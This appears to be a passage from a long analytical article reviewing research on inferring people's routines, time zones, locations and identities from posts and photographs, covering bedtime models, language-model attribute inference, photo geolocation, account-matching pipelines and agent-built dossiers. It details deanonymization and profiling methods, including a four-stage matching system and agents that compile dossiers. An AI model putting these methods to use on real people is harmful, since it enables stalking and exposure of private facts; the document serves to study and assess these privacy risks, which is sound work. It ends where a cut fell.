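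A correlation of 0.61 is strong enough to be useful, but it suggests that the estimates account for only about 37% of the variation in people's reported bedtimes (0.61 squared is about 0.37). Some of the remaining 63% may come from the reports themselves. Many were single remarks in a public discussion, while the posts could go back as far as 2005, and a person's bedtime can change a lot over that time. The researchers compare their result with a correlation of 0.47 between the hours people say they sleep and the hours measured in a sleep laboratory, but this is only loosely relevant because it concerns how long people sleep rather than when they go to bed.

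The percentages look less impressive when compared with a guess that uses no data. Most people go to bed at around the same time, so always guessing midnight would often be nearly right. The study does not report how accurate that guess would be, but its graph allows a rough calculation, since it groups bedtimes from 9 p.m. to about 3 a.m. If bedtimes were spread evenly over those six hours, guessing midnight would be within one hour for 33% of people and within two hours for 67%, well below the model's results.

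Real bedtimes tend to cluster, however, which makes a constant guess more accurate. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3 hours, always guessing the average would be within one hour for about 56% of people and within two hours for about 88%. The model would then be no better than the constant guess at getting within one hour, and worse at getting within two. But the correlation of 0.61 shows that the model can often tell an early sleeper from a late one, which a constant guess cannot do. It may therefore be better at ranking people by bedtime than at estimating exactly when each person goes to bed.

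An observer would learn most from the timestamps of people with unusual hours, such as night-shift workers, because a guess of midnight would be far off for them. They are also the most likely to have been excluded from the test. The model can return any bedtime, including 9 a.m., but the study does not show how often it would be right about someone who goes to bed then.

The minimum of 250 posts also needs caution. It is an average of only 2.6 posts per quarter-hour of the day, so chance can have a large effect. If someone's 250 posts followed the model exactly but were otherwise random, one or two daytime quarter-hours would probably be empty, and more than a third of those in the quietest part of the night would contain a post. Matching the whole curve reduces this problem because the result doesn't depend on any single quarter-hour. But the 159 users had written about 13,700 posts each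 on average, and the study does not give separate results for those near the minimum. With about 400 posts, teaspoon_atlas is much closer to the minimum than to the average.

Other errors would remain even with many thousands of posts:

- A nurse who alternates between day and night shifts has two sets of quiet hours. Combined, they make a shallow dip that may match neither.
- Someone who posts only between 6 and 11 p.m. is silent for 19 hours a day. The model's dip lasts about 11 hours and could fit in several places within that silence.
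- Scheduled posts can appear while their author is asleep.

The third problem affected how the researchers used the model on a larger group of 51,372 Reddit users whose time zones they knew but whose bedtimes they didn't. They removed accounts that looked automated, including any that published at least 2% of their posts at exactly the same minute of the day. This would catch a daily scheduled message, but not a person who schedules posts at varying times. The average estimated bedtime in this group was 12:12 a.m. For users in the United States it was 12:02 a.m., 22 minutes later than the average in a national health survey. That agreement is reassuring about the group as a whole, but it is weak evidence that any one person's estimate is right, because errors in both directions can cancel out in an average.

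### Weak correlations among Russian students

Two studies of young people on VK, the most popular social network in Russia, had found much weaker relationships. For *High Academic Performance Is Associated with Shorter Sleep and Later Bedtimes*, Dokuka and Smirnov (2020) collected 781,386 public posts by 3,483 members of a national panel, aged 20 and 21, who had agreed to share them. They compared the latest time of night at which each person had posted on a weekday during the survey period with that person's usual bedtime. The correlation was 0.23, so posting times accounted for only about 5% of the variation in bedtimes.

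The same posts were still informative about groups. Students with higher scores on a standardised reading test reported bedtimes about 20 minutes later for every 100 points, and their latest posts were about 15 minutes later. Differences between individuals partly cancel out across many students, but not when someone is predicting one student's bedtime.

In *Measuring adolescents' well-being*, Sivak and Smirnov (2020) had better information about sleep but fewer posts. They recruited 144 pupils aged 16 and 17 at a selective Moscow school, who used a phone app each morning for four months to report when they had gone to bed and woken up. The share of a pupil's posts written between 1 and 5 a.m. correlated at 0.2 with how often they went to bed after 1 a.m. The correlation rose to 0.25 when the researchers counted days with a late-night post instead of individual posts.

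Most of these pupils had written only about 5 to 10 posts in four months, so they stayed up late on many nights without posting. Among those with at least one post between 1 and 5 a.m., 71% had an average bedtime after 1 a.m., compared with 36% of those with none. A post at 2 a.m. is good evidence that someone was awake then, unless they scheduled it, but they could easily be awake without posting. The pupils who posted late slept 6 hours 40 minutes on school days, while the others slept 7 hours 10 minutes.

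The VK and Reddit results probably differ for several reasons. The Reddit users posted far more, and the model used the timing of their posts throughout the day instead of a single late post or a count of late posts. The Reddit study also excluded people with unusual bedtimes, which the national VK study did not do, as far as its description shows. Most people post only now and then, so the VK results may better show what a stranger could learn about them from timestamps alone.

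### From quiet hours to a time zone

Post times can also suggest a person's time zone. If people everywhere are mostly asleep at 4 a.m., the hour in UTC when a person posts least suggests how far their local time is from UTC. Investigators have long used this method. O'Reilly's *Time Zone*, a guide to internet forensics, calls it a "low-resolution method" but recommends it for ruling out parts of the world.

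*Home Location Identification of Twitter Users* (2014) compared the share of each user's tweets in different parts of the day and found that the daily curves for the four US time zones had the same shape, shifted in time. At 8 p.m. in New York, for example, many people are home from work and tweeting, while in California it is 5 p.m. and many are still at work. *Time-Zone Geolocation of Crowds in the Dark Web* (La Morgia et al., 2018) used posting times to estimate where the visitors of hidden forums lived, as a crowd rather than individually.

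The most thorough test came in 2026 and also concerned groups. Della Negra, Cinelli and Samory (2026), in *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years*, took 1,134 Reddit communities about particular places, such as cities, and tried to infer each one's time zone from its hourly number of comments. Their simplest method assumed that the quietest hour was 4 a.m. local time. If *h* is the quietest hour in UTC, then:

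offset = ((4 − *h* + 12) mod 24) − 12

The "mod 24" keeps the answer on a 24-hour clock. A community that is quietest at 10:00 UTC gets an offset of −6, which is Chicago's winter offset.

Their most accurate method compared a community's whole day with those of communities whose time zones they already knew. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *P*(*h*) log(*P*(*h*)/*Q*(*h*)), where *P*(*h*) is the share of the community's activity in hour *h* and *Q*(*h*) is the same share for a known community. It is zero when the two daily patterns are identical. The program gave each community the time zone of the known community whose pattern differed least from its own. In each of ten rounds, the researchers used 20% of the communities as references and tested the method on the rest.

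| Method | Exact time zone | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match among known communities | 74% | 0.48 hours |
| Quietest hour is 4 a.m. | 22% | 1.03 hours |
| Quietest hour is 4 a.m., after smoothing the curve | 13% | 1.16 hours |
| Random guess, weighted by how common each time zone is | 13% | 4.63 hours |

The smoothed version of the 4 a.m. rule was exactly right no more often than a random guess, but its average error was about a quarter as large. It tended to miss by an hour rather than put a community on the wrong continent. The methods achieved their best results with fewer than a thousand comments.

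Some of the mistakes had obvious explanations. Outsiders write most of the posts in the communities about Pyongyang and the Vatican, so the quiet hours reflect when outsiders are inactive, not residents. A few apparent mistakes were errors in the reference data. For example, mapping software had placed a community about the French region of Alsace in Alsace, California, but the method had put it in the right time zone.

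Della Negra and colleagues make no claim about individual users, who they say have more varied schedules and would require far more data to analyze. Early risers and night owls balance each other out in a community, but one person's late bedtime looks the same as a home further west. The quietest time for teaspoon_atlas, 09:45 UTC, falls in the hour that starts at 09:00, so the 4 a.m. rule gives an offset of −5. That would put the account holder in Cleveland rather than Chicago.

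More timestamps would not solve this problem, because the method finds a user's time zone by assuming they sleep at normal hours, and the bedtime model can't estimate when they sleep without already knowing their time zone. The estimated bedtimes of the 51,372 Reddit users had a standard deviation of 2.41 hours, not much less than the three-hour time difference between New York and Los Angeles. Part of that spread is estimation error, but it suggests that the hours when a person doesn't post would often fail to show which coast they live on. Those hours would be more useful for distinguishing Americans from people in East Asia.

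Even an exact time zone covers a large area. UTC+1 includes Denmark, Italy, Algeria and Cameroon, and telling them apart requires evidence from the text of the posts, such as the language or a remark about a local train. Language models later made this evidence much easier to find.

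## 2023 to 2025: language models infer places and personal facts from posts and photographs

Programs that inferred facts about people from their writing used to need labelled examples, such as posts by people whose age or sex researchers already knew, and collections of these were scarce. The usual source in English was a yearly competition called PAN, whose collections gave one to three facts about each writer, commonly sex and age. A program trained on them could guess a stranger's sex but not their city or job. Programs that inferred location in the same period needed coordinates.

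A language model has already learned a great deal about places, jobs and habits from its training text, so a user can give it some ordinary sentences and ask where the writer lives. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reported the first broad test of how well this works. It tested what models could infer about people from text supplied after training, whereas earlier privacy research on language models had mostly examined whether they repeat personal data from their training text.

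### The hook turn

Their best-known example is an invented comment, modelled on real ones, in a discussion of daily commutes. The writer complains about a nasty intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, placed the writer in Melbourne.

Melbourne's trams run down the middle of the road, and Australians drive on the left. At many junctions in the city centre, a driver turning right must wait on the left side of the road to keep the tracks clear. This is called a hook turn, and few drivers elsewhere ever make one. A tourist might mention a hook turn, but the words "my commute" and "always" in the same sentence suggest that the writer makes the journey regularly.

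The answer is probable but not certain, because cyclists make hook turns in other Australian cities and the writer may have moved since posting. Melbourne also has about five million people, and the comment doesn't reveal the junction, where the journey starts or when the writer leaves home.

Chen and colleagues repeat the example and add two remarks, one about a shop charging more for "34d" and one about watching *Twin Peaks* after school. "34d" is a bra size, so the writer is probably a woman. The series first ran in 1990 and 1991, and someone who was 12 to 17 in 1990 would have been 45 to 50 in 2023. Chen and colleagues give the same age range. Each step could be wrong, since people watch repeats and buy clothes for others. But a programmer using keyword lists would have had to think of hook turns, bra sizes and old television series in advance.

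### 520 Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues used 520 public Reddit profiles for their main test, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, or about 11 per person. They looked for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. None of these is a routine, although a person's job and city can suggest one.

The researchers read the Reddit comments and wrote down what they could infer about each user, without asking the users for the correct answers. They scored each inference from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty. They could see which subreddit (a Reddit community on one topic) each comment came from, and they could use a search engine for the hardest cases. This took about 112 hours and produced 1,184 labels. The researchers kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of, then gave the comments to nine language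 models without the subreddit names.

GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Larger models did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51%, and the largest scored 66%. Staab and colleagues estimated that using a model would cost a hundredth as much as using human labellers and be 240 times as fast.

GPT-4's first guess at a person's location was right 86.2% of the time. It had to name the place without the list of options it was given for sex or income. After commercial software removed the place names and other identifying details it could detect, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right, so many of its guesses did not depend on someone naming a town.

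These percentages measure accuracy only on the facts the researchers were confident about, which were 1,066 (26%) of the 4,160 possible facts across eight attributes and 520 profiles. They therefore don't measure the chance that a model can find out a given fact about a given person. The researchers were confident about 232 locations, and GPT-4 gave the expected one for about 200 people, or 38% of the 520. It may also have been right about some of the others, but there was no label to check its answers against.

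Even the 38% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary accounts, because Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 subreddits that they thought likely to contain personal information, including some about particular cities, such as Houston. The researchers inferred the labels themselves, so a match shows that the model and a careful reader reached the same conclusion. Both could be wrong if, for example, a user had lied about their age. The test also could not show a model outperforming its human labellers, because any disagreement counted as the model's mistake.

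The humans had one advantage: they saw the subreddit names, while GPT-4 saw only the comments. They could not have inferred 51 of the labels without those names, yet GPT-4 got many of these right. It was also more accurate on labels with a difficulty of 4 than on those with a difficulty of 3. For the harder labels, people often had to look up details that the model did not need to look up, such as the name of a local drink.

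### AutoProfiler's four agents

Eleven comments fit easily into one request to a language model, but an active account may have hundreds. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, May 2025) describes three difficulties with such accounts: most posts reveal nothing about their author, personal details tend to appear as hints, and people contradict themselves. Someone might talk about Seattle like a local without ever having lived there. A long history may also contain more text than a model can take in at once.

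Their system, AutoProfiler, divides the work among four agents, a scheme the researchers borrowed from the way police profile offenders:

- The Strategist decides what to do next and instructs the others.
- The Retriever collects the user's posts and comments, with their context.
- The Extractor looks for personal facts and records the evidence for each, with a confidence score.
- The Summarizer compares new findings with the existing profile and removes duplicates and contradictions.

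AutoProfiler's agents read an account in small batches until they have read all of it. They don't have a fixed list of attributes to fill in, so the profile can include anything from a person's height to a death in the family. AutoProfiler reads one account on one platform and, unlike the agents of 2026, does not search the open web.

The version that Du, Li and colleagues (2026) published at the ACL conference in July 2026 tests AutoProfiler on three sets of accounts. The 250 Reddit users were very active, averaging 857 posts and comments each. AutoProfiler produced an average of 86 facts per person after the researchers discarded the least confident ones. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 inferences and agreed with every one that had a confidence score of 4 or 5. But they had no independent information about these users, so they could have accepted a false inference about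 someone who only pretended to be from Seattle. The check also didn't measure how many facts the system missed.

The second set was 220 Twitter users whose personal details the researchers could look up: verified public figures, academics and doctoral students. With GPT-4 as the underlying model, 86% to 90% of the inferred facts were right, depending on the group. The researchers checked the facts about academics and students against personal homepages. They checked the facts about public figures using a separate copy of GPT-4, which might make the same mistakes as the first.

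Only the third set, SynthPAI, has a complete answer key, because its 300 users are invented. It also allows a direct comparison with the single prompt Staab and colleagues used. The table shows the results for both methods with GPT-4, and for an older kind of tool that only picks out personal details stated in the text. The first column repeats the 2023 Reddit results and isn't directly comparable with the others.

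| Attribute | Single prompt, Reddit users | Older tool, invented users | Single prompt, invented users | AutoProfiler, invented users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 86.2% | 29.5% | 80.0% | 88.1% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 40.7% | 73.9% | 95.4% |
| Age | 78.3% | 21.2% | 69.4% | 80.6% |
| Sex | 97.8% | 67.4% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 48.2% | 79.2% | 89.6% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 62.8% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
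| Education | 67.8% | 41.3% | 73.0% | 81.0% |
| Income | 62.5% | 26.2% | 66.7% | 75.6% |

On the invented users, AutoProfiler averages 87% across the eight attributes, and the single prompt averages 78%. Replacing the older tool with a single prompt improves results much more than replacing the single prompt with four agents. For location, the first change adds about 50 percentage points and the second adds 8, or about 5 with GPT-5.

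Du and colleagues credit the improvement to reading the text in smaller pieces and checking the results repeatedly. The length of the accounts can't explain it, since each invented user wrote only some 500 words, in about 26 comments of 19 words each. The checking does seem to help with irrelevant text. When the researchers replaced a tenth of each user's comments with other people's, location accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 87.7%.

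They also removed agents one at a time. To measure the effect, they gave GPT-4 the finished profiles of the verified Twitter users, told it that each described a well-known person, and asked for the name. GPT-4 named 72% correctly when the Extractor had worked alone and 92% when all four agents had worked together. The extra agents helped weaker models more. With Llama 3, the figure rose from 60% to 86%.

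The full system also used more than twice as much input text as the Extractor alone and cost 59 cents per account instead of 23, so some of the gain may come from the additional computation rather than from the division of roles. It took about 30 seconds, compared with roughly an hour for a person. Success at naming celebrities is a poor guide to how well the system would name private individuals, because the model already has a lot of information about celebrities.

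### Where a photograph was taken

Even when a website removes the coordinates from a photograph's file, the picture still shows buildings, plants and road signs. Computer scientists had built specialised programs to locate photographs from such details. By 2025, general-purpose models could do it too, especially reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

The best controlled study is *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 500 photographs with iPhones in and around six Californian cities and kept the coordinates to check the models' guesses. To imitate what people post, they staged more than 100 scenes, including selfies, with themselves as the subjects. The photographs fall into three levels of risk: an identifiable person away from home, a home or its immediate surroundings with no identifiable person, and an identifiable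 person at home. A separate group shows reflections in surfaces such as car bodies and windows. It was inspired by the case of a Japanese singer whose stalker reportedly found her address from the reflection in her eyes in a selfie.

The researchers gave the photographs to 13 models and to 268 people recruited online, who could search the internet but had less than six months' experience locating pictures. They counted how often the answers fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the true spot, the distance California's privacy law uses to define "precise geolocation".

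| | Within 564 m | Median error | Photographs answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 6.0% | 37.2 km | 99% |
| GPT-5, one guess | 17.4% | 4.4 km | 78% |
| GPT-5, best of three guesses | 22.0% | 2.2 km | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one guess | 19.7% | 4.6 km | 85% |
| GPT-4o, one guess | 6.0% | 0.4 km | 13% |

The median errors leave out photographs for which a model gave no usable address. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, seems to have the smallest error because it answered only 13% of the time, probably on the easier pictures. The share of photographs located to within 564 metres is a fairer comparison because it counts every photograph. By that measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about three times as well as the people.

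A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers about one square kilometre, which in a suburb can contain many hundreds of homes. The models placed fewer of the most sensitive pictures within this distance. The average share was 11.1 percentage points lower for photographs of homes than for photographs of people elsewhere, and it fell by another 2.8 points when the picture showed someone at home. The share was 3.5% for reflections. The models relied most on regional styles, architecture, vegetation and light, but they also used licence plates, street signs and rubbish bins. A typical porch or back garden has fewer of these clues than a street.

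### Newer models and other photographs

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) objected in *Not Where You Think* that California is a limited test. In October 2026 they published results for 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. Gemini 3 Flash, a small and cheap Google model, placed 25.7% of them within a kilometre and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents each. Broad features such as climate and terrain were usually enough to find the region, but finding the street depended on small local details. When the researchers altered a few of these details, the share placed within a kilometre fell to 3.8%.

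Other tests have produced much higher figures. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) reported that the best models placed up to 49% of street-level images within a kilometre. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) used street photographs from 109 sites in the centres of 30 cities popular with tourists, and grouped the sites by whether the models could usually locate them without help. Gemini 3.6 Flash was right to within a kilometre in 91.5% of its answers at the easier sites and 47.2% at the harder ones. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, was right in 85.4% and 34.0%. Weighting these figures by the number of sites gives roughly 65% for Gemini and 55% for Claude. These figures are a better guide to how well models locate holiday pictures than homes, because a model that recognises a museum district in Barcelona may still fail on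 a cul-de-sac near Sacramento.

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Its chart, *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, compares the models' median errors on 6,000 photographs with those of players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people locate street scenes. These players are a much stronger comparison group than the recruits in California. But YFCC100M is a collection of public Flickr photographs, so a model may have seen some of them in training.

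A test by Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using online evidence, avoided that problem. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, gave each model 52 photographs that had never appeared on the internet and asked for a single set of coordinates for each. Several models placed at least 10 of the photographs (19%) within a kilometre, and the best placed more than half within 25 kilometres. Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Gemini 4 Argon did best, but no model came close to finding the exact spot every time. The sample was small and the photographs were deliberately difficult, but the results are close to those of Shi and colleagues. A reasonable estimate is that a good model in late 2026 can place an ordinary outdoor photograph in or around the right city about half the time, and in the right neighbourhood perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the time.

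Many specialised geolocation programs compare a new picture with a library of reference pictures, and the same photographer often contributed to both. A program can then succeed by recognising the photographer's style or camera instead of the place. *Where or Who?* (2026) measured this problem in November by separating the photographers on one benchmark, so that none had pictures in both the test set and the library. The accuracy of three methods at naming the country fell by 27% to 39% relative to a control. The finding doesn't apply directly to a chatbot without such a library, but it is a reason to prefer tests with fresh photographs.

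### From a neighbourhood to an address

A stalker may already know roughly where someone lives. Zhang and Wang tested a similar situation by telling the models, truthfully, that a picture came from near a named place up to six kilometres away. At the harder sites, the models often just repeated the hint, so the typical answer was as far from the truth as the named place was. At the easier sites, the hint made Gemini less accurate even when the named place was close by. A nearby hint helped the three weakest of the five models.

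The researchers also asked the models to confirm or reject a particular place: was this photograph taken within 150 metres of it? They scored the answers with a measure called *d′* (d-prime), which separates the ability to tell right places from wrong ones from a general tendency to say yes:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of right places that the model accepts, *F* is the share of wrong places that it accepts, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that accepts both equally often scores 0. One that accepts 69% of right places and 31% of wrong ones scores about 1, a modest standard that no model reached at the 150-metre tolerance. When the models accepted a wrong place, they gave a confidence of at least 0.8 in 83.8% of cases, so a user could not rely on the stated confidence to spot errors and could easily go to the wrong person's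 home.

Even a perfect answer gives only where the photographer stood. For teaspoon_atlas's picture of the icy lakefront, that is a point on a public path. The photographer could live miles away and may have walked there only once.

These tests mostly give a model one picture at a time. Shi and colleagues assumed the attacker had no caption, posting history or time of capture, and Luo and colleagues assumed the attacker had no other information about the target. A person's posts often provide all of these. A dozen pictures of the same view from a kitchen window, posted on weekday mornings, would reveal more than any one of them alone, and the captions might name the café downstairs.

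## 2026: agents identify account holders and compile dossiers

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose the posts or photographs and a language model interpreted them. In 2026, three studies had agents search for the material too. In February, Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts. In May, Chen and colleagues started with people's names and collected facts about them. In December, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues had an agent compile long dossiers on volunteers and compared it with private investigators (*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, 2026). A name or a dossier can supply the outside facts, such as an employer or a home address, that a stranger needs to interpret someone's posts and infer their routine.

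### Naming the people behind accounts

Deanonymization is hard to test on anonymous strangers because researchers can't check the agent's answers, and every right answer exposes someone. Lermen and colleagues therefore worked mainly with people they could already identify. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, usernames, personal web addresses and code repositories. It kept employers, universities, interests and the names of people the user knew. The researchers then gave each summary to an agent with web search and asked it to identify the person.

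The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%. It gave no name in nearly all the other cases. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52%, and precision between 72% and 90%. People who link their accounts to their real names are easier to identify than most, so the 67% is a poor estimate of the risk to someone who has tried to stay anonymous.

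One test did involve people whose identities were supposed to be hidden. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details to protect them. Another researcher, Li, had already tried to identify 24 of the scientists and succeeded with six by matching the projects they described to published papers. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the interviews of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine to be right. In the other two cases, something in the interview contradicted the named person's academic profile.

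The nine are 7% of all the interviews but 27% of those the agent worked on. Lermen and colleagues caution that they checked the matches by hand, without an answer key. The test also suited the method unusually well, since a scientist's description of a distinctive project can nearly match the title of a paper, while posts about coffee and late trains are much less specific.

### Matching accounts in four stages

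When an agent uses a commercial search engine, it is hard to say how much of its success is due to the agent and how much to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that works without web search. It compares two fixed collections of profiles in four stages:

- **Extract:** a language model reads each person's posts and summarises whatever might identify them, such as their job, interests, writing style and chance remarks.
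- **Search:** the system converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the profiles with the closest numbers.
- **Reason:** a language model reads the closest candidates and picks the best match, or none.
- **Calibrate:** the system scores its confidence in each match and drops those below a threshold.

For comparison, the researchers adapted a well-known older attack, in which Narayanan and Shmatikov had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public reviews on the film site IMDb. The adapted version reduces each profile to a list of attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages, and counts rare attributes more heavily than common ones:

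similarity = (total weight of the attributes that both profiles have) / (total weight of the attributes that either profile has)

Suppose two profiles both mention Chicago (weight 1) and a rare programming language (weight 4). If only one also mentions an employer (weight 3), the similarity is (1 + 4) / (1 + 4 + 3), or about 0.63.

In the largest test, the system received 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The table shows its recall at two levels of precision.

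| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and Search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full system found the accounts of about 445 people and made four or five mistakes. The older method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of the people, but its scores did not distinguish right guesses from wrong ones, so a strict threshold excluded almost all the right ones. Most of the improvement at 99% precision came from having a language model read the candidates.

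The study's best-known result is a recall of up to 68% at 90% precision, compared with almost zero for the best older method. In the Hacker News test, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts to about 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated from this trend and estimated a recall of 45% with a million candidates and 27% with a hundred million. The last estimate assumes that the straight-line trend holds for a pool more than a thousand times larger than any they tested.

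This test resembles a stalker's search for a hidden account when they already know the target's name. An ex-partner knows far more about the target than a LinkedIn page shows. But the people in the test had not hidden their accounts, while someone avoiding an ex-partner may leave out their job and city.

### Two halves of one account

Few people publicly link their accounts, so the researchers also made artificial pairs by splitting single Reddit accounts in two. One set had 9,781 people who had discussed films in both a large general community and at least one smaller one. The system had to match the two halves using only the films each person had mentioned, their apparent opinions of those films and the dates. It matched 8.5% of the people at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99% precision, where the older method matched none.

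The older method did badly on Hacker News partly because it could use only a fixed list of attributes. In the film test, both methods had the same information, so the much smaller difference between them was due to the matching itself. Recall also depended heavily on how much people had written. At 90% precision, it was 3.1% for people who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

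For the third dataset, the researchers split accounts by date and discarded a year of comments in between. The system had to match 5,000 earlier halves to a pool of 10,000 later ones. It found the later half for a third of them at 99% precision. Someone who leaves an account to escape a harasser and starts a new one under another name a year later is in a similar position. But the people in this test had kept the same username and had no reason to write differently in the second half. Someone starting afresh might change the subjects they discuss, and the test didn't measure how much that would help.

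Here, the Calibrate stage instead had a language model compare the proposed matches two at a time and judge which was more plausible, and the system ranked them all from the results. This improved recall, but it needs many targets to compare, so it would help a mass profiler and not someone looking for one person.

### When most accounts have no match

In all of these results, every account had a true match somewhere in the pool. A real attacker would usually face many accounts that have none. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens to precision then:

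precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a true match. *T* is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly, and *M* is the share that it matches to the wrong person. *F* is the share of accounts without a true match for which the system still names someone. For the program that examined 100 accounts with a match and 900 without, the formula gives 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.006 + 0.045), the same 51% as before.

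Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. With π at 0.0001 and *T* at 0.09, the formula gives that precision only if *F*, the share of unmatched accounts the system wrongly names, is about one in a million. They measured *F* on 5,000 unmatched accounts, which is too few to establish such a low rate. Even if the system wrongly named none of those 5,000, the true rate could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000, and precision would then be under 2%. They present their conclusion about such rare matches as a conjecture, and it should be treated as one until someone tests it on a much larger set.

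The models may also have seen some of the accounts during training. The researchers suspect that most models' training text includes Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn. They point out that recall at high precision rose when they let the models reason longer, which memory alone would not explain.

### From a name to a profile

Chen and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which a stranger already has a person's name and wants to know more. They sort what a stranger can learn into three tiers, according to how much work it takes:

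- **Direct identifiable information** appears outright in a source, and an ordinary keyword search can find it. An email address is an example.
- **Contextually inferred information** is implied by a single source. The city of the driver who complained about a hook turn belongs here.
- **Aggregated mosaic information** comes from combining several sources, none of which contains it.

Their example of the third tier is a student who posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a security conference, with the personal details covered, and says it is for their first paper. Another of the student's posts mentions good food near campus, and the platform shows the city it was posted from. If that city has only one university, the conference's public list of accepted papers can reveal the student's name, even though the screenshot hides it.

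The researchers built an agent called IcebergExplorer to measure how much a stranger could find. It starts with only a full name and a main affiliation, such as a university. It searches the web, checks whether each promising page is about the right person, and adds, corrects or deletes facts in a list. It then looks for gaps in the list and searches again.

Chen and colleagues first tried the agent on 30 people chosen at random from the first authors at a computer science conference, all of whom had consented. The researchers checked every fact by hand and removed duplicates. They ran it with several language models and also gave the task to human experts.

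| Investigator | Facts per person | Share of facts that were right | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93.1% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92.4% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79.2% | 14 minutes |

The study's summary combines figures from different runs when it gives an accuracy of over 90%, a time of under 10 minutes and a cost of under $3. The cost is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes. GPT-4o was fast and accurate enough, but it refused to work on 30% of the people.

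The agent found many more facts than the experts but, unlike them, it also made mistakes. At these rates, a profile made with Gemini contains about seven false facts, and one made with GPT-4.1 contains about 21. The experts spent only 18 minutes on each person, so they might have found more in a longer search.

Researchers are also unusually easy to profile. Chen and colleagues chose them because their papers, jobs and professional pages are public, which makes facts easy to check and the result close to a worst case. The largest categories of facts were accomplishments and online presence. A list of 90 facts may therefore include many publications and prizes, which would be much less useful to a stalker than a home address.

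In a second test, 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations checked the facts the agent found about them. This avoided a weakness of the first test, in which the researchers judged their own system's output. With GPT-4.1, the agent found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92.3% of them. Only 60% of its photographs showed the right person.

Oddly, GPT-4.1 did much better here than in the first test, where only 79.2% of its facts were right. The volunteers may have been easier to profile, or they may have judged the facts more leniently than the researchers did. The researchers also counted facts without clear details as invalid, which a volunteer might not do. About half of the study's main participants were scholars, and Chen and colleagues say the results are probably an upper bound.

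### Dossiers on volunteers

Paleka and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the February study, let their agent work for much longer. Two news reports detail the main results. According to the Russian report *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), the agent needs a name and enough information to distinguish the person from others with the same name. It then searches social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services that look people up in leaked data.

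Some of what the agent found may have come from leaked customer records, which anyone can get through a paid service of this kind, rather than from the person's own posts. Deleting old posts would not have hidden that information.

The researchers compiled dossiers on about 140 volunteers, and 89 read theirs in full and answered a questionnaire. All had given informed consent after an ethics review, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. Because they chose to take part, they are not a cross-section of the public. The agent inferred some people's time zones from their code commits, so the group included some programmers, whose work leaves more public traces than most. The results could also be biased if people with dull or inaccurate dossiers were less likely to finish reading them.

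The average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce. The volunteers gave the dossiers an average accuracy rating of 8.2 out of 10. About 80% found at least one fact that they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. Their median estimate of how long a person would need to do the same work was 30 hours. This is a guess, since most of them had no experience of investigating anyone, although they knew the life being investigated well.

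Some of the findings were very private. The agent worked out from two sets of dates that one volunteer's relationships had overlapped, an affair the volunteer had thought was well hidden. It linked another volunteer to their father, a colonel, although neither had ever written publicly that they were related. It also found that a volunteer's father had disappeared years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. In the questionnaire, 27% said the information could seriously harm them or people close to them, 爱范儿 reports.

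### The comparison with private investigators

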